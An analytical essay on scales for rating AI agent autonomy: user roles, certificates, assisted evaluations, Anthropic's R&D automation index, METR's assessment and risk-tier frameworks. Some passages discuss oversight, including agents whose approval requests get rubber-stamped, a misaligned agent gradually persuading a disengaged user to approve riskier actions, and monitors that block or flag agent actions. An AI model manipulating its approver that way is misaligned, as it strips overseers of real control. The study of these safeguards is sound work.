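The clearest test of the roles on real products comes from Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, working from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers. They did not test how the agents behaved. Most of the agents operated across a range of levels:

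- An ordinary conversation with a chat assistant is at L1, but "deep research" in the same product can be anywhere from L3 to L5.
- ChatGPT Agent ranges from L2 to L4, and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout.
- Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, is at L4 to L5, and gives users little opportunity to intervene once it has started.
- HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, is at L1 to L3 while a customer designs an agent. The finished agent can run at L5, set off by events such as a change in a database.

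This supports the claim that autonomy is a design decision, since one product can offer several levels. It also shows that someone other than the developer often makes that decision. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but the business that builds the agent can change the setting. Similarly, Feng and colleagues require L4 agents to have customisable conditions for seeking approval. A user who removes all the conditions has something very close to an L5 agent.

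Staufer and colleagues also found four products that act autonomously but have no documented way for users to stop them. The only user control L5 requires is an emergency off switch, so an agent without one doesn't fit any level of the scale. The four products may have off switches that are missing from their documentation.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a company. The procedure would run as follows:

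1. The developer writes an autonomy case, which is an argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher.
2. The developer submits the case together with a working copy of the agent, deployed privately for testing.
3. The outside body runs its own private tests to see whether the agent meets the objectives set out in the case.
4. If it does, the body issues a certificate for that level. If not, it asks for a revised agent, a revised case or both.
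5. The certificate goes into the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents can read it.
6. If the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment change, the developer applies for renewal. A minor change may need only a quick review.

The autonomy case copies the structure of a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a given setting. In an L3 case for the research agent, the objective might be that the agent never settles on a plan without the user's feedback. The argument might be that the software halts until she replies, and the evidence might be records of test runs. The scope would be one model and one set of tools on one kind of computer. This limited scope partly serves the purpose of the operational design domain in J3016, which the five levels otherwise lack.

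Certificates could help developers decide what to test. For L4 and L5 agents, developers might focus on long-term planning, and for L2 and L3 agents, on how the agent decides when to ask for feedback. Certificates could also help with assembling teams of agents. In a team of only L1 agents, all of them wait for instructions, while a team of only L5 agents may communicate so little that nobody can easily steer or debug it.

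Renewing certificates could be a serious burden. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 products let customers choose among models from different providers. Under the proposed rules, switching the model changes the technical specification, which invalidates the certificate. The body would have to certify every permitted combination, or the developer would have to restrict customers' choices. The same applies to approval settings that customers can turn off.

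Showing that an agent goes "no higher" than a level is also harder for some designs than others. If the payment system refuses every transfer until a person clicks a button, the outside body can inspect the mechanism. If the developer has merely instructed a language model to ask before taking consequential actions, the body can only sample its behaviour, and 200 correct test runs don't rule out a failure on the next one. Feng and colleagues list this as an open question for L4, since an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. Certificates would probably work best where ordinary software enforces the limit.

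### The assisted evaluation

Ordinary benchmarks have an agent complete tasks alone, so they measure what it can do but not how it involves a user. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest an assisted evaluation, in which a standby user, either a person or another AI agent, helps when necessary and records the help. The evaluator sets a success threshold, T. In the first round the agent gets no help, and if it reaches T, it is at L5. Otherwise, the user provides approvals and rejections in the next round, as at L4, then advice and preferences, as at L3, and so on until the agent reaches T. The help recorded in that round determines the agent's level.

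Here is an example with invented numbers. The benchmark has 50 tasks, and T is 80%, or 40 tasks.

| Round | Help available | Tasks completed (invented) | Reaches T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 27 (54%) | No |
| 2 | Approvals and rejections | 33 (66%) | No |
| 3 | Advice and preferences as well | 41 (82%) | Yes, so L3 |

Rating an agent at L1 this way takes five rounds. To save money, the evaluator can start at the level they expect, then reduce the help if the agent succeeds and increase it if the agent fails.

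However, this result depends on the agent's capability. If the developer installs a better model but leaves the interface, tools and permissions unchanged, the agent might complete 42 tasks in the first round. Its rating would then rise from L3 to L5, although nobody had made a new decision about the user's role. The rating also depends on the choice of T. The original agent would be at L4 with a T of 65%, and at L2 or below with a T of 90%. Harder tasks would also lower the rating.

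Feng and colleagues intend the evaluation to measure autonomy "alongside, but distinctly from, capabilities", but the procedure doesn't achieve this, apparently because it measures a different quantity from the one they first describe. They first say that an evaluation should measure how much involvement an agent requests, which depends largely on its design. The procedure then finds the least involvement the agent needs to succeed, which depends largely on its capability.

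Sometimes the two coincide. An agent that halts until somebody approves its purchase will fail when nobody is there, and pass once the user can say yes. The evaluation puts it at L4, correctly. But consider three other agents:

- One asks the user for advice at every stage but continues with its own best guess if she doesn't reply. It passes the first round and gets L5, even though its users spend all day answering questions.
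- Another never asks for anything, has no way to receive help, and fails most of its tasks. It is at L5 by design, but it never reaches T, so the procedure gives it no level.
- The last gets L3 because it chooses poor datasets without advice. It has no mechanism that makes it wait for the advice, so in real use it may go ahead and choose them anyway.

The last agent is the most worrying for certification, because its L3 rating reflects how badly it works when left alone, while a certificate is supposed to mean that it won't act alone. An evaluation closer to the definition would keep the available help constant, have the standby user answer every request, and record what the agent asks and whether it waits for the answer. It would score task success separately.

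The assisted evaluation is still useful for a different purpose, which is helping a developer decide how much autonomy to give an agent based on how much help it needs to do the job well. "Levels of AGI" tries to answer roughly this question with general forecasts in its "unlocking" column, while an assisted evaluation would answer it for one agent and one set of tasks.

### A benchmark that varies human participation

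*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a trial of the procedure. It ran the same tasks with different amounts of human participation. In one setting, the agent worked alone. In another, the agent and a person worked back and forth as equal partners. In the setting with the most participation, the person also volunteered relevant information at a fixed point. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, always played the person, and GPT-4.1 also served as the judge. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025. The results are therefore weak evidence about real users or the newest agents, but they can be used to test the logic of the evaluation.

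With GPT-4.1 as the agent, pass rates rose as the simulated person took a larger part:

| Tasks | Agent alone | Equal partners | Person volunteers information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (115 tasks) | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research (30 tasks) | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

The settings don't correspond exactly to the five roles, but they can illustrate the effect of a threshold. If T is 60%, the agent passes as an equal partner in research but needs the extra information to pass in coding. If T is 80%, it doesn't pass in any of the settings. The same agent would therefore get different levels for different kinds of work at the lower threshold, and no level at the higher one.

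The procedure also assumes that more involvement leads to more success. This was true here on average, but at the final step the agent gained 27 tasks and lost 13 that it had previously solved. On research tasks, it gained eight and lost seven. In a separate set of 31 airline customer-service tasks, GPT-4.1's pass rate fell from 16.1% alone to 9.7% with a partner, a difference of only two tasks. An evaluator who stops at the first round to reach T could miss such losses.

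An agent may need more help than it requests. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, with a partner available on the research tasks, used less human input than any other combination of model and task type. It delivered a proposal in 86.7% of cases, but none passed. It behaved like a highly autonomous agent, but an assisted evaluation would have kept lowering its autonomy level. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, passed 1.7% of the coding tasks both with and without a partner, so extra help would not have revealed any level at which it worked.

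### Rating capability and permission separately

One way to avoid the confusion is to use two scales. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil, does this. They praise the five roles for describing clearly what people do, but object that the roles include no explicit way to assess an agent's capability or the consequences of giving it a particular level of autonomy.

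The procedure starts by rating an agent's capability from C1 to C5. This rating caps its permitted autonomy, which runs from A1 to A5, so a C4 agent can have at most A4. Reviewers then consider the possible harm, whether people can reverse it and who is accountable, and lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

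The paper describes two deployed systems. One finds gaps in drilling data, diagnoses the cause and starts jobs to fill them. Its capability is rated C4, but a person has to approve consequential actions (A3) because a bad repair job can corrupt other data. The other system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is rated C3 but may only give advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. According to the paper, the data system could also run at A2 with the same capability rating.

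This is good practical support for the claim that developers can set autonomy separately from capability, though the developers rated their own systems and didn't compare outcomes at different permitted levels. The ceiling also fits poorly with Zheng and colleagues' statement that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, because their table limits every C1 system to A1, where it acts only when a person calls on it. The ceiling makes more sense for open-ended work than for narrow tasks, since an unattended calculator agent of the kind Feng and colleagues describe would break the rule while doing very little harm.

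### An approval away from the same outcome

Feng and colleagues concede that agents at different levels can be equally risky. Some AI companies' safety frameworks set a risk threshold at the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning money. An L5 agent that earns money alone would cross this threshold, while an L4 agent that needs a person's approval would not. But if one simple approval is enough for the L4 agent to succeed, the risks are similar.

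They use the example to argue that companies should examine degrees of autonomy instead of recording only success or failure. The example also weakens the case for using a certificate as evidence of safety. Requiring approval reduces risk only if the user reads and understands requests well enough to refuse bad ones. Feng and colleagues identify rubber-stamping, where users approve actions without examining them, as an open problem at L4. They also worry that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve riskier actions.

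The value of an approval also depends on the action. For the research report, L4 and L5 differ mostly in convenience, since the user can discard a bad report. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that commits changes to a source-control repository, where developers can reverse them, with an agent that sends irreversible commands to an industrial chemical process. Both might run at L4, but a careless approval would do far more damage at the chemical plant.

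### The same words on other scales

The word "consultant" has nearly opposite meanings in the two best-known schemes. In the older scheme, *Levels of AGI*, the AI is the consultant at level 2, contributing only when a person calls on it. In the newer one, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user is the consultant at L3, where the agent runs the project and consults the user. The older scheme's AI consultant is closest to L1 in the newer one. "Collaborator" is at level 3 in the older scheme and L2 in the newer one. Lassiter and Bent avoid the ambiguity by writing "AI as a consultant" and "user as a consultant". Product names can also mislead, since OpenAI's Operator is at L2, where the user is a collaborator, not an operator.

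Feng and colleagues don't cite Sheridan, Parasuraman or the driving standard in either published version of their paper, although the roles look like descendants of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels from 1978 and Liu and colleagues present them that way. Feng and colleagues take their definition of autonomy from robotics and human-robot interaction, and their human-centred approach partly from "Levels of AGI". Their references show only an indirect link to Sheridan and Verplank, through "Levels of AGI", which cites the 1978 work.

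There is a precedent for relating newer levels to the old scale. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) matches each of its own five levels to a range on the ten-level scale. The five roles also need ranges, as in this approximate mapping to the 2000 wording:

| Role | Nearest levels on the 2000 list | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | 1 for the overall plan; 2 to 5 for the agent's contributions | The agent can help with one part while the user does the rest |
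| L2, collaborator | 4 or 5 for the shared plan; 1 for the user's tasks; about 7 for the agent's | The list has no level for dividing up the work |
| L3, consultant | 5 for the plan; about 7 for most steps | Advice is richer than a yes or no |
| L4, approver | 5 for actions that need approval; 7 or 8 for the rest | One job combines two very different arrangements |
| L5, observer | 7 or 8 | The user can still shut the agent down, so it is not at 10 |

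The ranges are wide because the old scale describes a single decision, while a role describes a whole job. At L4, for example, the agent chooses a dataset without asking but has to wait for permission to log in.

None of the five roles matches level 6 on the 2000 list, where the computer gives the person a limited time to veto an action. Suppose an agent tells its user that it will book a flight in ten minutes unless she objects. It doesn't wait for her approval, as an L4 agent would, but she can still prevent the booking without shutting the agent down, which she couldn't do at L5.

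## Rating how much of AI research is done by AI, from AL0 to AL5

Many agents belong at more than one level because they handle different parts of a job in different ways. Rating tasks instead of agents avoids this problem. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, proposed a rating from 0 to 5 for each task in AI research and development (R&D). In September, Anthropic used the scale, written AL0 to AL5 for "automation level", to report how much of its own R&D its model Claude performs. Forecasters care about this figure because many expect AI progress to speed up greatly once AI can do all the research by itself.

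### Epoch AI's task list and rubric

Forecasters often extrapolate from what is easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. According to Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), these proxies leave out much of a researcher's job, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success. Epoch AI proposes listing the tasks that make up the job. The precedent is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the American economy, but its descriptions are too broad for this purpose. For example, the first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

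Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled over sixty tasks from earlier literature and brainstorming and sorted them into six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, "Run", covers monitoring training runs, keeping large hardware clusters working, and keeping customer-facing models reliable. If AI seemed likely to automate two parts of a task at very different times, they split the task. They also split work that depends on research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, into finer tasks because people disagree about how well AI can do it.

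They then rated how far current AI automates each task. This is the rubric in paraphrase:

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Adds nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasionally helps with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing a write-up | The same work in the same way |
| 2, assists | Meaningfully speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
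| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the outputs |
| 5, autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and hopes that others will find better methods, such as benchmarks inside AI companies. Rating is difficult partly because the steps between levels depend on different things. The step from 1 to 2 depends on how much AI improves the work, the step from 3 to 4 mostly on how closely people direct it, and the step from 4 to 5 on whether they still supervise. If an agent writes a whole program from a one-line request and a researcher then checks every line, the work could be rated 4 based on the agent's share of it or 2 based on the amount of review.

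A complete list with perfect ratings wouldn't settle how close AI is to doing all of AI research. Some tasks may disappear. For example, AI systems may not need to write each other memos about their results. Epoch AI also accepts that future systems might make progress in ways unlike human research, in which case the list would leave out the work that mattered.

### How Anthropic built its index

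In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covered how much of the company's R&D is done by AI, how well people and software oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic calls its measure of AI's share of the work the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype that the company plans to update regularly.

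The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports the method:

1. Anthropic sampled its internal records from July 2026, including messages on Slack, and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks.
2. It grouped these into 542 categories at different levels of detail, of which 378 are the most specific.
3. Claude investigated how the tasks were done and how much AI contributed.
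4. A separate Claude grader assigned the automation levels.

The last step was to convert the ratings into shares of the company's R&D work. In August 2026, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3.

The absence of AL5 work depends partly on how AL5 is defined. Epoch AI's rubric requires only that AI do a task from end to end with little or no human involvement. According to Mint, Anthropic describes an AL5 system as one that would identify a problem, determine what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. An agent that converts each day's test results into a standard format, with nobody checking the output, seems to meet Epoch AI's definition but may not meet Anthropic's, because a person chose the problem. Anthropic could therefore have a fair amount of unattended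 routine work and still report nothing at AL5.

The meaning of AL4 depends on what counts as supervision. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and the company analysed over a billion of their decisions from that month, too many for people to review individually. A monitoring system checks every action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system examines transcripts afterwards and sends about 50 a week to human reviewers. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, so researchers may also be reviewing the agents' results separately. But an AL4 rating doesn't distinguish a researcher who reads the code from one who only looks at the final chart.

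### What changes when the level belongs to a task

When each task has its own level, the same model can be at AL2 for choosing research directions and AL4 for writing test code. ZGCM-1's developers rated the stages of their own project in a similar way. A company can also report the distribution of ratings across tasks, which is more informative than a single level for "Claude".

The rating describes a working practice at one company, so a buyer can't use it to predict how independently the same model will work elsewhere. The rating can also change without any change in the model. If researchers get tired of giving detailed instructions and start making one-line requests, some tasks will move from AL3 to AL4. A better model that no longer needs the instructions could cause the same move. Anyone who wants to know whether capability or permission has increased would need to measure them separately,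 as Zheng and colleagues do at ExxonMobil.

Dividing work into tasks also doesn't fully remove the problem of mixed levels. 15,000 tasks spread over 378 specific categories is an average of about 40 per category. If each category gets one rating, that rating may cover some tasks that an agent finished alone and others where a researcher rewrote most of the agent's work.

### The line between AL3 and AL4

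The headline figure of 26% depends heavily on where the grader draws the line between "close direction" and supervision. Epoch AI's rubric allows people to correct the course at AL4 but doesn't specify how often. Here is an example with invented numbers. A company has 100 categories of equal weight. Eight are at AL2 or below, and in the other 92 an agent does most of the work but may need corrections along the way:

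- 14 categories typically need no corrections;
- 12 need one;
- 20 need two or three;
- 46 need four or more.

| Corrections allowed at AL4 | AL2 or below | AL3 | AL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| One | 8% | 66% | 26% |
| Up to three | 8% | 46% | 46% |

All three rules are reasonable readings of the rubric, but the headline figure ranges from 14% under the strictest to 46% under the most lenient, even though the agents and researchers behave identically. The share at AL3 or above stays at 92%. If the eight lowest categories are all at AL2, the average rating rises only from 3.06 under the strictest rule to 3.38 under the most lenient.

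A consistent rule would make comparisons over time more reliable, but it could still make a modest change look dramatic. Suppose that six months earlier every category needed two more corrections than it does now. AL4's share would then have risen from zero to 26% under the rule that allows one correction. Two fewer interruptions per task would be a real improvement for researchers, but the headline would make it look as if AI had taken over a quarter of the company's research.

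Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% is therefore good evidence that its researchers were delegating more, provided the grader applied the same standard to both months. It is weaker evidence of how much more. Outsiders could better judge the size of the increase if Anthropic published the full distribution, with examples of cases just above and below the line.

### Claude as the grader

Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Using Claude is understandable, since people would struggle to read the records of 15,000 tasks. A separate grader also helps, because it doesn't have to defend the investigator's conclusions. But similar models may well make the same mistakes. If Claude tends to credit an agent for ideas that came from the researcher's prompt, both the investigator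 and the grader could do so.

Incomplete records may lead even a perfect grader to the wrong rating. Agents leave detailed logs of their work, but a researcher may correct an agent's plan in a conversation that nobody writes down, which would make the agent look more independent than it was. If someone uses Claude for a task and reports only the result, the records may instead understate AI's share of the work.

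Human graders could test for some of these problems by rating a random sample without seeing Claude's ratings. But the overall agreement rate wouldn't be enough. If people agreed with Claude on 90% of the 378 specific categories, they would disagree on about 38. If the categories had equal weights and all the disagreements were at the line between AL3 and AL4, the headline figure could be off by 10 percentage points in either direction. Anthropic says it plans to embed independent evaluators to monitor key metrics such as these. They could start with the cases near that line.

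### The choice of weights

Any statement that 26% of "the work" is at AL4 requires a decision about how much each task counts. Neither Mint nor Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports what weights Anthropic used. The choice can matter as much as the ratings do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small laboratory does only two kinds of work:

| Weight | Writing test code (AL4) | Choosing experiments (AL3) | Share at AL4 |
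|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for each category | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Number of tasks | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Hours of staff time | 300 | 700 | 30% |

Weights based on current activity also shift as AI takes over more work. If agents cut the staff time for writing test code from 300 hours to 100, the share at AL4 by staff time falls from 30% to 12.5%, even though AI is doing more. Counting tasks has the opposite problem. When agents make test code quicker to produce, researchers may request ten times as much of it, which raises the AL4 share even if the researchers make just as many decisions as before.

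A company could avoid both effects by fixing the weights in a base month, as some price indexes do with a fixed basket of goods, but a fixed list gradually goes out of date. Anthropic's sample came from July 2026, and if the company applied the same categories to February, it may have missed kinds of work that people were doing then and had abandoned by July.

### From the share of work to the speed of progress

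The index is meant to help people track the pace of AI development, but the share of work at AL4 doesn't produce a proportional gain in speed. The main reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code.

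As an example of how this applies to the index, a project might take 100 days without AI, with steps that must happen one after another. Of those days, 10 might go to work that is now at AL2 or below, 64 to work at AL3 and 26 to work at AL4. These shares roughly follow Anthropic's results, but the speeds used here are invented. If AL4 work goes five times as fast, AL3 work goes twice as fast and the rest stays the same, the project takes 5.2 + 32 + 10 = 47.2 days, which is about 2.1 times as fast overall. If only AL4 work speeds up, the project takes 79.2 days, which is about 1.3 times as fast.

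In this example the speed-up depends more on the AL3 work, which the headline leaves out. The rubric also doesn't measure time saved at AL3 or AL4. A task could move up to AL4 without getting faster if supervising the agent took as long as directing it had.

Output is also hard to convert into speed. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. He calculates that, if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

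### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for this work, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

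METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

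The estimate is fairly sensitive to method. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the benchmarks cover easily checked tasks, which could exaggerate the real improvement.

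METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration but considered this very uncertain. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain in productivity doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

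These findings fit the idea that the AL4 share is a poor guide to speed. The faster growth began in October 2025, but less than 1% of Anthropic's work was at AL4 even in February 2026. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the growth in late 2025. Staff also told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with fully autonomous work contributing less. That description matches the large amount of work at AL3 better than the headline.

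However, the findings don't confirm the 26% figure. The conclusions and data summary that thezvi quotes don't mention the R&D Automation Index. The summary lists related material, including staff surveys, amounts of code and internal documents on autonomous research contributions. Anthropic redacted the detailed version of this list, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how much that material influenced the result. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

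In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The dispute is partly about another cut-off, a doubling of research speed. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Both statements can be true, but "not yet 2" sounds much more reassuring than "about 2".

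Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from the automation ratings that Claude will be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that the research may be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Such a forecast depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, because only two values for AL4 have been published. If the AL4 share was 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, a straight line reaches 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve reaches 92%. Neither curve can be used to predict when work will reach AL5, because the index has not yet recorded any work at that level.

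## Autonomy levels in risk tiers, policy proposals and law

An autonomy level becomes a rule when it carries a consequence, such as a ban, a security review or a required signature. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue for the simplest such rule, that nobody should build agents at the top level. Later proposals have more steps, each with its own controls.

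### A scale based on control of the program

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face rank systems by how much a model controls the flow of the program around it, meaning which code runs, in what order, and when the program stops. The last column of this table applies their scale to an imaginary help desk at an online shop.

| Level, lowest first | What the model decides | What people decide | Help desk example |
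|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the flow | Everything | The program displays the model's summary of a complaint |
| Router | Which preset path the program takes | What happens on each path | The complaint goes to refunds or to technical support |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What the functions do | The model picks the refund function and enters $40 |
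| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | The model looks up orders and issues refunds until it has settled the complaint |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing | The model writes and runs a script that changes the order database |

The scale doesn't record whether a person approves the model's choices. A coding agent that writes and runs new code is therefore at the top, even if a developer reads every line before it runs. The same agent would be at L1 in Feng and colleagues' five user roles, because the user approves each action.

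Mitchell and colleagues also define the top level more narrowly, as systems that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". A ban based on the table's wording would prohibit ordinary coding agents, including closely supervised ones. Under the narrower definition, they would be allowed as long as something outside the model limits what their code can do, such as a sandbox (an isolated environment with no access to other systems). The narrower rule seems closer to what Mitchell and colleagues want, since they favour "semi-autonomous" systems that leave people some control.

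### Does risk rise with each level?

To support the ban, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles. They drew 14 values from these statements and judged how a higher level of autonomy would affect each one. They concluded that the risk grows for nine values, including accuracy, privacy, safety, security and truthfulness. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they expected both risks and opportunities.

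Part of the argument is that errors compound. A mistake by a simple processor produces one wrong answer, but a multi-step agent may base its next ten steps on the mistake. If each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and nothing corrects them, an agent completes a 10-step task without an error about 90% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. The decline may be less steep for real agents, which can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes.

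The security argument is better because it explains why the top level might differ in kind from the others. At the first four levels, developers write all the functions the model can use, so they can leave out dangerous ones or block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create a function nobody anticipated, so a list of approved tools no longer covers everything the agent can do.

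However, none of this measures harm at different levels. Mitchell and colleagues write that their analysis "reveals" that risk increases with autonomy, but "reveals" is too strong a word for a structured set of judgements. The claim is plausible when everything else about a system stays the same, including its tools, data and required approvals, but it fails as a comparison between different systems. A tool-call system that can pay any amount from a company's bank account could do much more damage than a "fully autonomous" agent that writes code in a sandbox containing only copies of public data.

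Their historical example has the same weakness. In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people cross-checked the warning systems and found the error. The incident is a strong argument for having people check irreversible decisions. But the computers only issued a warning, which would put them near the bottom of the scale, and the danger came from the action the warning might have triggered.

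Reavis (2026), head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk. He says the same level of autonomy is far more dangerous when an agent handles financial transactions than when it takes minor actions that are easy to undo. He does not discuss the ban, but his argument is the best basis for a reply to it. If he is right, a rule should restrict combinations of autonomy and permitted actions, and a ban on one level will be too strict for some agents and too lenient for others.

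Mitchell and colleagues respond to people who draw no distinctions between agents and to people who want full autonomy for its scientific or economic benefits, but they do not address this opposing view. Their conclusion that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit" is hard to reconcile with their finding that each higher level makes an agent more assistive. They would need to show that this benefit disappears at the highest level, or that the risks outweigh it there.

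The case for the ban is strongest for agents that really have no outside limits, because nobody can list such an agent's actions in advance, so nobody can check that all of them are harmless.

### From a user role to a risk tier

Liu and colleagues count the argument for a ban among works that take a position without offering a repeatable way to classify agents. Their TrustX framework, ARC, published in July 2026 by researchers at the Responsible AI Institute, is an attempt to provide one. A company assesses an agent as follows:

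1. It records the agent's type, name, industry and region.
2. It completes the agency checklist from Bommarito and colleagues. The result is for information and doesn't affect the risk tier.
3. It chooses one of the five user roles. L1 and L2 count as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium, and L5 as high.
4. It scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how much the agent may do and whether people can undo it.
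5. It ticks additional factors, such as handling personal information. These affect which controls ARC recommends but not the tier.
6. The software combines the role and the scores into a tier, and each tier has its own controls.

An agent is in Tier 1 if it scores 1 on every dimension, Tier 2 if its highest score is 2, and Tier 3 if it scores 3 on any dimension or is at L5. Liu and colleagues call this a "critical dimension" approach, because low scores on other dimensions can't offset a serious risk on one.

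The formula also includes an average, with a threshold of 1.5 between low and medium risk, but the average can never change the result. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already moves the agent out of Tier 1.

The user role affects the tier almost as little. L3 and L4 are meant to raise borderline agents to Tier 2, but these agents should already be there because they should score at least 2 on autonomy, one of the twelve dimensions. An agent scores 1 on autonomy only if a person must be involved in every action. L5 makes a difference only in unusual cases. For example, an agent that someone watches live and can switch off might score 2 on autonomy, but L5 would still put it in Tier 3.

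### An invoice agent in ARC

To see the effect of the rules, suppose a company has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, matches them with orders, and pays those of up to $1,000 through the company's bank. It asks a manager to approve larger payments. The agent is at L4 because the manager is an approver. This table compares the scores Liu and colleagues give a typical transaction agent with the scores their rubric seems to require for this one.

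| Dimension | Typical transaction agent | Invoice agent | Reason for the invoice agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 | The manager can intervene |
| Decision scope | 1 | 1 | Each decision concerns one invoice |
| Temporal coupling | 1 | 1 | Payments are independent of each other |
| Action authority | 1 | 3 | It carries out transactions |
| System reach | 1 | 3 | The bank is a third party |
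| Blast radius | 1 | 2 | Errors affect a department's budget |
| Persistence | 2 | 3 | It remembers past payments indefinitely |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 | The company may not recover a payment |
| Control authority | 1 | 1 | It controls no other agents |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | Invoices are confidential |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | 1 | It does not combine data to infer anything new |
| Data egress paths | 1 | 2 | It sends data to the bank and the manager |
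| Total (average) | 15 (1.25) | 23 (1.92) | |
| Tier | 2 | 3 | |

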